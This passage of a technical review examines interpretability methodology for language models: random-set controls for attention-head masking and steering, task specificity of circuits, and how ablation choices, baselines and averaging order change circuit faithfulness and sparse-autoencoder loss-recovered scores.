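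| | Masking | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 12 discovered sets | −0.01 to 0.13 | −0.30 to 0.17 |
| Random sets | Averages within 0.004 of zero | Single sets from −0.34 to +0.84 |
| Discovered sets that beat all 20 random sets | 7 | 0 |

Masking therefore separates some of the discovered heads from random ones, but steering does not. The set with the highest masking score had a steering score of 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. The discovered heads would have looked unusually easy to steer if compared only with a random set near −0.34, and unusually hard if compared only with one near +0.84. Two earlier studies of such heads each used a single random set, one study for steering and the other for masking. This is a much more serious weakness for steering, because the steering scores of random sets from the same layers could differ by as much as 1.1.

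The masking result also held up under stricter controls. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for each of the two strongest discovered sets, which had scores of 0.116 and 0.126. These scores were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. After correction for 12 tests, the p-value for both sets was 0.048, the lowest that 250 draws allow. The other five sets that had beaten all their controls were compared with only 20 draws each, so they could not have passed the correction however strong their effects were.

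To test whether any heads that attend strongly to images would give the same result, Kadir and Sonntag drew further control sets that also matched the discovered heads in image attention. All seven sets of discovered heads still beat every control. The matching was only approximate, because it sorted heads into five broad groups by image attention. In a more direct check, masking the 100 heads with the most image attention in the whole model gave a score of −0.002.

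They also masked sets chosen to cause general damage, including three whole layers and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. The highest score was 0.025. Blocking most of these sets from attending to text considerably impaired the model on a question it could answer from the text alone. These heads therefore matter to the model, but it doesn't need them to read the image.

A negligible effect can still have a low p-value. In another masking experiment, Kadir and Sonntag hid one photo of a grid from the heads and compared the effect of hiding the right photo with hiding a wrong one. The highest possible score was 0.716, and the best sets scored between 0.18 and 0.38. One set scored only 0.001 but still scored higher than all 100 of its random sets, because the random sets' scores hardly differed from zero. Its p-value was 0.010, the same as for the best sets.

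The steering result may depend on the strength of the intervention. Kadir and Sonntag followed earlier work in adding 10,000 to the attention scores for the chosen photo and subtracting 10,000 from those for the rest of the image. The softmax then puts nearly all of each head's attention on the chosen photo. In a small trial they used 3 instead, which multiplies the unnormalised weight on the photo by about 20 and divides the weight on the rest of the image by the same factor. The two sets with the highest masking scores then had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, above all five of their random sets. With five random sets the p-value cannot be below 0.167, so this is only a hint. If the result holds up, the discovered heads do have a special influence on the answer that the usual steering strength hides.

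### When a few random sets do enormous damage

Counting standard deviations made sense for masking because the random sets varied little, but it can be badly misleading when a few control sets do far more damage than the rest, as in Borobia and colleagues' experiment. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which was 7.6 for the intact model. Removing the six attention layers raised it to 625, while removing six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 across five random sets. By this comparison, removing the attention layers does only a sixty-sixth as much damage as removing random ones.

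But one of the five random sets included the first layer and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, so removing the attention layers did more damage than removing one of these sets typically did. Borobia and colleagues point out this variation and urge caution. It would have helped to exclude the first layer from the random sets, because that layer uses linear attention and removing the attention layers leaves it in place. Averaging the loss instead of perplexity, its exponential, would also have given the extreme set much less influence.

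Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found the same problem with single neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for writing code. For each of many Python constructs, such as the for loop, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons (7,373 of 147,456) that respond most strongly to it. For 16 of these constructs, the grammar fixes the next token at certain positions. Wilam zeroed the neurons for each of the 16 and compared the loss at those positions with the loss after zeroing random sets of the same size.

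A few random sets happened to include neurons that are critical to the model's performance, and ablating these sets did far more damage than ablating the others. Each new draw could include such neurons, so the spread of the control sets kept growing as Wilam added draws. A result in standard deviations would therefore have depended on the number of draws. Wilam instead compared each construct with the average of 200 random sets and counted how many constructs were above that average.

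At the end of the model's main training, 14 of the 16 constructs exceeded the average for the random sets, and the median excess was 0.40 nats. If each construct had an even chance of exceeding the average, the probability of 14 or more doing so would be 0.002. A few very harmful random sets raise the average and make it harder to exceed, which makes this sign test conservative. But the test also overstates the evidence by treating the constructs as independent, although many of them share neurons. For example, about a quarter of the neurons for the for loop also belong to the set for a comprehension, which also uses the word "for".

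Wilam also ranked each of the 16 constructs against 320 random sets. Eight did more damage than every random set, and all eight passed the Holm correction. With 16 tests and 320 draws, the lowest possible corrected p-value is 16/321, or just under 0.05. The evidence is stronger for neurons in general than for any one construct, since half of the constructs did not stand out clearly on their own.

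### Matching heads on what they do

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used a much stricter control. They studied how Pythia models learn the IOI task and found that the models pass through a stage where they prefer the wrong name. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts. They attributed much of the error to a group of heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs at the last token with averages from prompts in which no name repeats, the model's preference for the correct name improved.

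Because this ablation improves the answers, a control has to show that ablating similar heads would not help as much. For each selected head, Dahiya and Blondin looked for others in the same layer with similar values on six measures. Three measure how much the head attends from the last token to each of the names. The others are the size of the head's output, how strongly that output favours the repeated name, and how much the information the head reads at the first mention depends on which name is there. They built 200 control sets of the same size and tested them all on new names and new sentence templates.

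They did this for the official Pythia model and for a separately trained model with the same architecture. The table gives the improvement in the logit difference.

| Model | Selected heads | Range of the 200 control sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Pythia-160M | 1.092 | −0.023 to 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Separately trained model | 0.319 | −0.007 to 0.316 | 0.005 |

In the first model, the selected heads did almost twenty times as well as the best control set. In the second, they beat the best control set by only 0.003. The two models have the same p-value because it depends only on rank, so researchers should also report the range of the controls. On a stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain relative to a third, unrelated name, at least one control set in the second model did better than the selected heads. Dahiya and Blondin therefore claim a clear separation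 only for the official model.

Even that separation is less surprising given how they selected the heads. They first ablated each head by itself and kept those whose ablation improved both the probability of the correct name and its margin over the other names. In the official model, 21 of the 144 heads passed this test, and all 21 were selected. Every control head had therefore already failed it on other prompts. The comparison does show that the six measures cannot account for the effect, since heads with similar values did not produce it. But it was unlikely to find other heads with the same effect, because most of them had already been selected.

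### Random circuits

The natural control for testing whether a circuit is sufficient is a random circuit of the same size. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this control on a small particle-physics transformer with 16 attention heads. The model scored an AUROC of 0.953 with only the six heads of a proposed circuit left, and an average of 0.869 (standard deviation 0.125) with six random heads.

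The circuit is thus only 0.67 standard deviations above the random average. This understates how well it did, because the score cannot exceed 1 and some random sets did very badly, which widened the spread. The paper rightly prefers the rank. Only eight of the 200 random sets did as well as the circuit, so its p-value is 9/201, or 0.045. The rank also shows that the circuit is far from unique. There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads out of 16, and if 4% of them do as well, there are about 320 alternatives.

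Random circuits can be much too easy to beat when they are made of edges instead of heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested 75 circuits in five Pythia models on a copying task, comparing each with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. The random edges came from anywhere in the model and did not have to connect. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets.

This was almost bound to happen, because copying a word requires an unbroken path for information from an earlier token to the output. In the largest model, the circuits kept about 2.8% of the edges. A random set of that size contains any particular path of three edges with a probability of about 0.028³, or 1 in 46,000. Most random sets therefore consist largely of disconnected pieces. Beating them shows that the circuit's edges form connected paths, but a circuit with many unnecessary edges would also beat them.

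The control also cannot distinguish between competing circuits. Circuits for the same model often differed considerably, and in the largest model, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of the edges that appeared in either. Yet all of them passed the control, and further tests found no reliable evidence that they computed different things.

A harder control would start from a set of edges that already connects. In a similar later experiment, the same researchers took the edges common to circuits from all five kinds of input, then added edges found with only one kind. These raised accuracy by between 0.12 and 0.76, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1–3%. The random edges had a working structure to join, so this comparison is more informative about the particular edges added.

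Another way to make the control harder to beat is to give the random circuits more edges than the candidate. Shi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. One of their tests of published circuits, the sufficiency test, compares a candidate's faithfulness with that of random circuits of a chosen size. The circuits for IOI and for the task of naming a later year were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's size. Those for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) and for completing the documentation of a Python function outperformed random circuits with 30% of the model's size.

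A small circuit can do better than a random one that keeps nine tenths of the model, because the random one can miss edges that the behaviour needs. Suppose that a candidate circuit has 100 edges and the behaviour needs all of them. A random circuit that keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9 contains all 100 with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Shi and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that, if the candidate really is the mechanism, a random circuit should be as faithful as the candidate only as often as it happens to contain the candidate. If random circuits match it more often than that, other parts of the model can also produce the behaviour.

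Shi and colleagues' second test, for partial necessity, compares the damage from removing the candidate with the damage from removing random circuits. The choice of reference circuits matters here too. When they drew these circuits from the whole model, removing the candidate did not always do significantly more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size.

This doesn't necessarily mean the candidates are wrong. A random circuit drawn from the whole model can include some of the candidate's own edges, as well as parts that the model needs for every task, like the first layer in Borobia and colleagues' experiment. Backup heads may also make up for some of the loss when the candidate is removed. But a researcher who reported only the drop from removing such a candidate would have no grounds for calling it unusually important, because removing a random circuit might have caused a drop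 just as large.

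## Whether the damage is specific to the task

Ablating a circuit can harm performance on a task more than ablating any of the random controls and still reveal little about that task in particular, because the circuit's components may be necessary for every task. Researchers also have to measure performance on other tasks to learn which ones depend on those components.

### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani compare the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of other tasks. Here is a made-up example with two tasks.

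| Circuit ablated | Fall in addition accuracy (points) | Fall in IOI accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 60 | 72 |
| IOI circuit | 58 | 75 |

A task's specificity gap is the fall in its accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits. Addition accuracy falls 60 points when the addition circuit is ablated and 58 when the IOI circuit is, so its gap is 2 points. The gap for IOI is 75 − 72 = 3 points. If ablating random sets of the same size lowers either accuracy by only 5 points, both circuits do far more damage than the random control, but neither is specific to its task. If ablating the IOI circuit lowered addition accuracy by only 10 points, the gap for addition would be 50.

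The gap is measured within a column, so the task stays the same and only the circuit changes. Comparing along the first row would suggest that the addition circuit matters more for IOI than for addition, when IOI may just be easier to disrupt. Huang measured the same heads on copying and addition, so that comparison had the same problem.

A small gap can also be misleading. If ablating either circuit reduces accuracy to chance, the gap is zero however different the circuits are.

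### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani measured the gap on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers;
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)";
- IOI;
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the prompt;
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B.

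Patching every neuron separately would take too many runs, so the study used two methods that estimate all the effects together. Both multiply the change in an activation between the clean and corrupted inputs by a gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes with that activation. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even for an important component. Relevance patching (RelP) changes how the gradient passes back through the model, for example by treating attention patterns as fixed.

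For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's consensus circuit contains every component selected on at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed this circuit on 200 new prompts and compared the result with a random set from outside the circuit, matched in the number of components of each type. Their formula for necessity is

necessity = (accuracy after ablating the control − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

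If the intact model scores 80%, the control leaves 70% and the circuit leaves 30%, necessity is 0.5.

They did all this twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with single MLP neurons. In the table, reuse is the share of one prompt's circuit that also belongs to the consensus circuit. The reuse figures are medians, and the rest are means.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
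|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

So circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt but barely specific to the task. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but most of the neurons that matter on one prompt are not in the consensus circuit. Mean ablation gives the same pattern.

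The neuron circuits differ greatly in size, which could affect their gaps. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit has about 170 neurons for ARC Challenge and about 6,900 for CopyColors, so ablating the CopyColors circuit would probably do more damage than ablating the others because of its size alone. But size can't explain the result for ARC Challenge, because ablating its small circuit removed at least 55% of the model's accuracy on that task, while ablating the other tasks' circuits, most of them much larger, removed at most 31% on average.

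Neuron circuits were not specific for every task. On IOI, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI prompts also had no effect on accuracy, but ablating the features selected on each prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This may explain why ablating the neuron circuit had no effect.

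Low reuse may also mean that one task definition covers several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another, although this did not happen for arithmetic.

### What the circuits have in common

Li and Subramani attribute the small gaps to overlap between the circuits for different tasks. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits of heads and blocks found with EAP-IG had an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks. The circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less, at 0.23. Neuron circuits for different tasks had an overlap of at most 0.19, except those for the two ARC tasks, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

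Some of the overlap between circuits of heads and blocks follows from their fixed size. EAP-IG gives MLP blocks high scores, and in Gemma 2 2B the addition circuit consists of about 24 of the model's 26 blocks. Any two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 must share at least 22. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks should also damage performance on any task. Only two blocks remain outside the circuit, so a random control drawn from the rest of the model can't match the circuit in component type. The same problem arises in Llama-3.2-3B, where the addition circuit contains all 28 blocks. The necessity of these circuits may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing blocks and removing heads. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it uses no random control.

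Circuit size can affect whether the damage is specific to the task. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of heads and blocks on each prompt, the addition circuit was specific in most models. The gaps for neuron circuits also shrink as the circuits grow, falling to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP for circuits built from the top 30% of neurons.

Overlapping circuits could still contain a few components specific to one task, so Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, but ablating those exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

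They suggest that the exclusive components for the other tasks are either noise from the discovery method or relevant parts that cannot support the task alone. Another possible explanation is the definition of "exclusive". For this test, a component belonged to a circuit only if the method selected it on all 1,000 prompts. A component selected on every IOI prompt and on 999 of the Boolean prompts would count as exclusive to IOI, even though both tasks may depend on it.

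In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani did not analyse further. The other three are attention heads, and they recorded where each one attended from the last token, using 16 prompts per task. One head placed 76% of its attention on the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attended mostly to the prompt, particularly the digits in addition problems, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. The third divided its attention between the marker and the prompt, and attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads do. These patterns suggest general-purpose roles, but they only show which tokens the heads read from, not how later layers use the result.

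### Coarse units or general machinery

Li and Subramani discuss two possible explanations for the overlap. Heads and MLP blocks may be too coarse to isolate a task. Each MLP block in these models has between 8,192 and 9,728 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block while depending on different neurons in it. Even a single neuron could serve several purposes, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Alternatively, models may reuse general operations across tasks, such as retrieving a word from the prompt or recalling stored knowledge. The overlap would then reflect how the model works, and may be one reason it can handle unfamiliar tasks.

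The neuron results favour the first explanation, because the circuits separate when the units are smaller. But EAP-IG and RelP, like patching, detect only what differs between the clean and corrupted inputs, so all six tasks could rely on thousands of neurons that never appear in a circuit. Zeroing a whole block zeroes these neurons too. A block could therefore contain both task-specific and general-purpose neurons, in which case both explanations would be correct.

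The gaps for heads and blocks hardly increased under mean ablation, so the loss of a constant signal can't be the main reason the circuits look unspecific. The result still doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because mean-ablating a whole block removes the varying signals for every task.

A more direct test would divide each shared block into the neurons selected only for task A, those selected only for task B, and those selected for neither. If ablating A's neurons harms only A and ablating B's harms only B, the block was too coarse a unit. If ablating the unselected neurons harms both tasks more than ablating the same number elsewhere, the block also contains neurons that both tasks need. To show that both tasks use those neurons for the same computation, a researcher would have to change what the neurons do in one task and correctly predict the result from their role in the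 other.

### Shared components and shared algorithms

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits GPT-2 medium uses for IOI and for Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The circuits shared 25 of 32 heads (78%), and Merullo and colleagues argued that the model solves both tasks by a similar process. Li and Subramani object that such overlap can't show whether the tasks share an algorithm or only use components that every task needs.

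The objection applies to the 78% figure, but Merullo and colleagues also had better evidence. On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads, which play the role of the S-Inhibition heads on IOI, were active but did not single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 81.5%. The heads that copy the answer then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers also redirected a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than the response of the copying heads, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to produce the gain, whereas they did not set the copying heads' attention directly.

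Other claims of shared circuits rest on comparisons between similar tasks. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Ablating head 9.1 reduced performance by 35%, 28% and 43% respectively. They limited their claim to tasks with a common abstraction, but results from three such tasks can't establish whether the head also matters for unrelated ones. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, found overlapping circuits in a small model trained only to edit strings. Some of these circuits could perform each other's tasks. For example, a circuit for repeating the last symbol also copied a string.

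Even then, tasks may share only the last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that two tasks with yes-or-no answers may share components because of how the model produces the answer, not because it weighs the evidence the same way. The same caution applies to CopyColors and the ARC tasks, which all require the model to answer with the letter of an option. Their RelP circuits of heads and blocks had overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86.

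Studies of edges have produced different results from Li and Subramani's. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten main tasks in five models. Every circuit included all the MLP blocks, but the median overlap in edges was 0.11, or 0.10 after excluding the edges common to all circuits. Circuits can therefore contain the same MLP blocks but connect them differently.

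Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of one task's performance survives when only another task's circuit is left intact. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used the same measure in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* and found that arithmetic and grammar circuits mostly could not do each other's tasks. The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were similar, but the circuit for spelling out the same expressions was different.

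Kisako and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't prove that mechanisms are independent, because a few shared edges may account for much of the behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an extreme case, in which copying circuits found with common words also worked on rare ones and vice versa. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the circuits in those six differed in both structure and function.

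The separation that Kisako and colleagues report is compatible with the small specificity gaps for heads and blocks. In their grammar task, the corrupted partner of "The keys on the cabinet" is "The key on the cabinet". Edges outside the circuit take their values from that partner, so they still carry all the information the two sentences share. Cross-task faithfulness therefore tests only whether two tasks use the same parts of the model to distinguish a clean prompt from its partner. Zeroing a whole MLP block removes those parts along with any general-purpose computation in the block.

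## How the definition of the intervention changes a circuit's faithfulness score

Cross-task faithfulness and the ordinary faithfulness scores in circuit papers both depend on the values a researcher puts into the edges outside the circuit. An ordinary score compares the circuit with the intact model and usually also with a fully ablated one.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores of this kind. If m is the average of some metric, such as the logit difference, then

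faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

completeness = [m(complement) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Here m(M) is the intact model's value, m(circuit) is the value after ablating the complement, m(complement) after ablating the circuit, and m(∅) after ablating both. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, despite the name, because none of the behaviour should remain after ablating the circuit.

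### The baseline sets the scale

Suppose that the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone has 3.

| Fully ablated model | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) | 50% |
| 0 | (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) | 75% |
| −4 | (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) | 87.5% |

The circuit's logit difference is always 1 below the full model's, but the formula divides that gap by 2, 4 or 8, depending on the baseline. All three baselines could occur on IOI. Mean ablation over balanced prompts removes the information that distinguishes the two names, so the fully ablated model's logit difference is about 0. Counterfactual ablation with the names' roles swapped gives about −4, because every component now has the activation it would have if the other name were correct. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 would then score 50%. A baseline of 2 is possible if the ablation spares some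 part of the model that still favours the correct name.

For a given task and ablation, the baseline doesn't affect which of two circuits scores higher. It matters when someone reads 87.5% as nearly perfect or compares scores across tasks or models.

The score also depends on whether the baseline ablates the same components as the circuit test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) evaluates circuits of MLP neurons in the later layers of a model. Its circuit test mean-ablates the other neurons in those layers and leaves every attention head and all MLP layers before layer 16 intact, but its baseline ablates all heads and all MLP neurons. An empty circuit would therefore not score 0, because the intact heads and early layers still contribute. Suppose the metric were 4 for the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 2.5 with only the late neurons ablated. An empty circuit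 would then score 62.5%. A circuit with a metric value of 3 would score 75%, but it would score only 33% if the baseline ablated just the late neurons.

Papers also use the same words for different quantities. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which amounts to setting the baseline to 0. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, faithfulness is the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's, so 0 is the best score, and completeness is the accuracy that remains when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left intact.

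### Loss recovered in sparse autoencoders

Researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders with a score that has the same form. They replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and measure how much the language model's loss rises. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (reconstructed loss − clean loss) / (zero-ablated loss − clean loss).

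Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 3.2. If the baseline is zero ablation, with a loss of 10, the autoencoder scores 1 − 0.2/7, or 97%. With a baseline loss of 5, the same autoencoder scores 1 − 0.2/2, or 90%.

Zeroing the residual stream gives an especially lenient baseline, because it removes the token itself and everything the earlier layers have computed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score against this baseline. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million learned directions, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

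Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure. It doesn't depend on an ablation, and it reflects that a large model needs a lot more compute for even a small improvement in loss. But calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models, and outside researchers often don't know this.

A mean baseline is easier to adopt. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average activation over a batch, arguing that zeros can disrupt the model's encoding of positions and exaggerate the ablation's effect. The mean already contains what the activations have in common, so the score measures only how well an autoencoder reconstructs what varies between tokens. Other papers, such as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still use a zero baseline, so "loss recovered" percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

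The choice of replacement values also affects evaluations of methods that rate the importance of a model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of these methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed inputs.

### Six choices behind one score

For circuits, the ablation affects both m(circuit) and the baseline. Miller and colleagues describe a circuit test in terms of six choices. They found that seven well-known papers each used a different combination, and they tested how much the choices matter. The table includes the combination that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate the IOI circuit.

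| Choice | Options | IOI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those specified | Specified |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
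| Set to replace | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

With this combination, the circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Wang and colleagues computed the means separately for each position from sentences with three unrelated names, using about seven examples per template. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
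|---|---|
| Ablating edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resampling instead of the mean | Lower (statistically significant for nodes but not for edges) |
| All token positions instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| More prompts behind each mean | Higher |
| Sentences where the repeated name comes first, instead of second | Higher |

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its edges and token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified positions, the test that best fits this definition, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit departs from the full model by favouring the right name more strongly, probably because the ablation has removed parts that weaken that preference. Those parts may include connections between the circuit's own heads, which ablating edges also cuts.

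Miller and colleagues argue that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges. So the same list of heads could have looked like a good or a doubtful explanation, depending on decisions that might seem like technical details.

Two other circuits were also sensitive to the method. The Docstring circuit completes the documentation of a Python function in a small attention-only model. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling nodes at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much higher under mean ablation than under resampling. It scored low when restricted to the positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that its computation at other positions also matters.

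The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about a third, the same as guessing. When they resampled the whole model, accuracy fell to 0%, a clear case of spoofing, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling but far higher under mean ablation. These results don't refute the original claim, because the researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

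Some qualitative conclusions hold across different replacement methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples teach the model to add one to every sum. Ablating a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition. Accuracy on the altered task fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary sums rose to 100%, whether the experimenters replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, means or activations from a matching ordinary prompt. Accuracies of 0% and 100% can still hide differences in the logits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* routinely checks whether results depend on the intervention by measuring the effect of the same heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

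### The order of averaging

Even when the interventions are identical, two researchers can report different scores because they average differently. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers (2 + 2)/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the full model's logit difference. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%.

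Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before expressing the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. This happens because each percentage is divided by the full model's logit difference, which is tiny on prompts where the model gives the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the prompt scores 20,000%, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

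Averaging first is therefore more stable, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the circuit is 2 logits too low on one prompt and 1 too high on the other. These errors average 1.5 logits in size, which you can't see from either score, 80% or 125%. The IOI circuit has the same problem: the middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so it reproduces the model's behaviour on average but fails to on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

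### Two correct circuits for one program

Miller and colleagues tried to settle which test is right by using a model whose circuit is already known. The model is a transformer compiled from a short program by Tracr, a tool that converts programs into model weights. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

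The model uses only one MLP block and one attention head. The block marks every "x", and the head averages the marks over the current and earlier positions. The head also reads the position codes directly from the input to determine which positions to include. The edge from the input to the head carries both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

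- Zero ablation deletes the position codes. The head can no longer tell which positions to average, so the circuit has to include the edge.
- Resample ablation takes the edge's value from another input of the same length. The characters change, but position 3 has the same code in every input. The output stays correct, so the circuit doesn't need the edge.

Mean ablation could give either answer, depending on whether the researcher averages separately for each position.

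The choice between zero ablation and resampling had already affected an evaluation of circuit-discovery methods. Conmy and colleagues compared three automated methods, all based on resampling, with the circuit needed under zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit needed under resampling, which all three recovered perfectly. Conmy and colleagues had counted the methods as wrong for leaving out an edge that makes no difference under resampling.

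### Is the ablation part of the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that no circuit is optimal for a set of prompts alone, because the ablation helps to define the task. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation for those who take that prediction for granted and want to know how the model chooses between names.

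This argument is convincing for information that all the prompts share. In the compiled model, the researcher has to decide whether finding the current position counts as part of the task, because no experiment can settle that. But other differences in their results have little to do with the task. Mean ablation and resampling from the same prompts remove the same information, yet they gave the IOI circuit different scores. The order of averaging and the number of prompts used to compute a mean are measurement choices, and treating them as part of the task would let researchers excuse almost any discrepancy.

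Zero ablation is also a poor way to find out why a model predicts a name as the next word, because setting activations to zero may itself disrupt the model. Resampling activations from ordinary text, where most next words are not names, would test this more directly.

Some of the choices have a right answer, as Miller and colleagues accept. If researchers define a circuit by edges and token positions, they should test it by ablating edges at those positions.

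### Causal scrubbing

A circuit specifies which components matter but not what each one does, so the usual test leaves everything inside the circuit running on the original prompt. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test, in which the hypothesis must also specify what each component represents.

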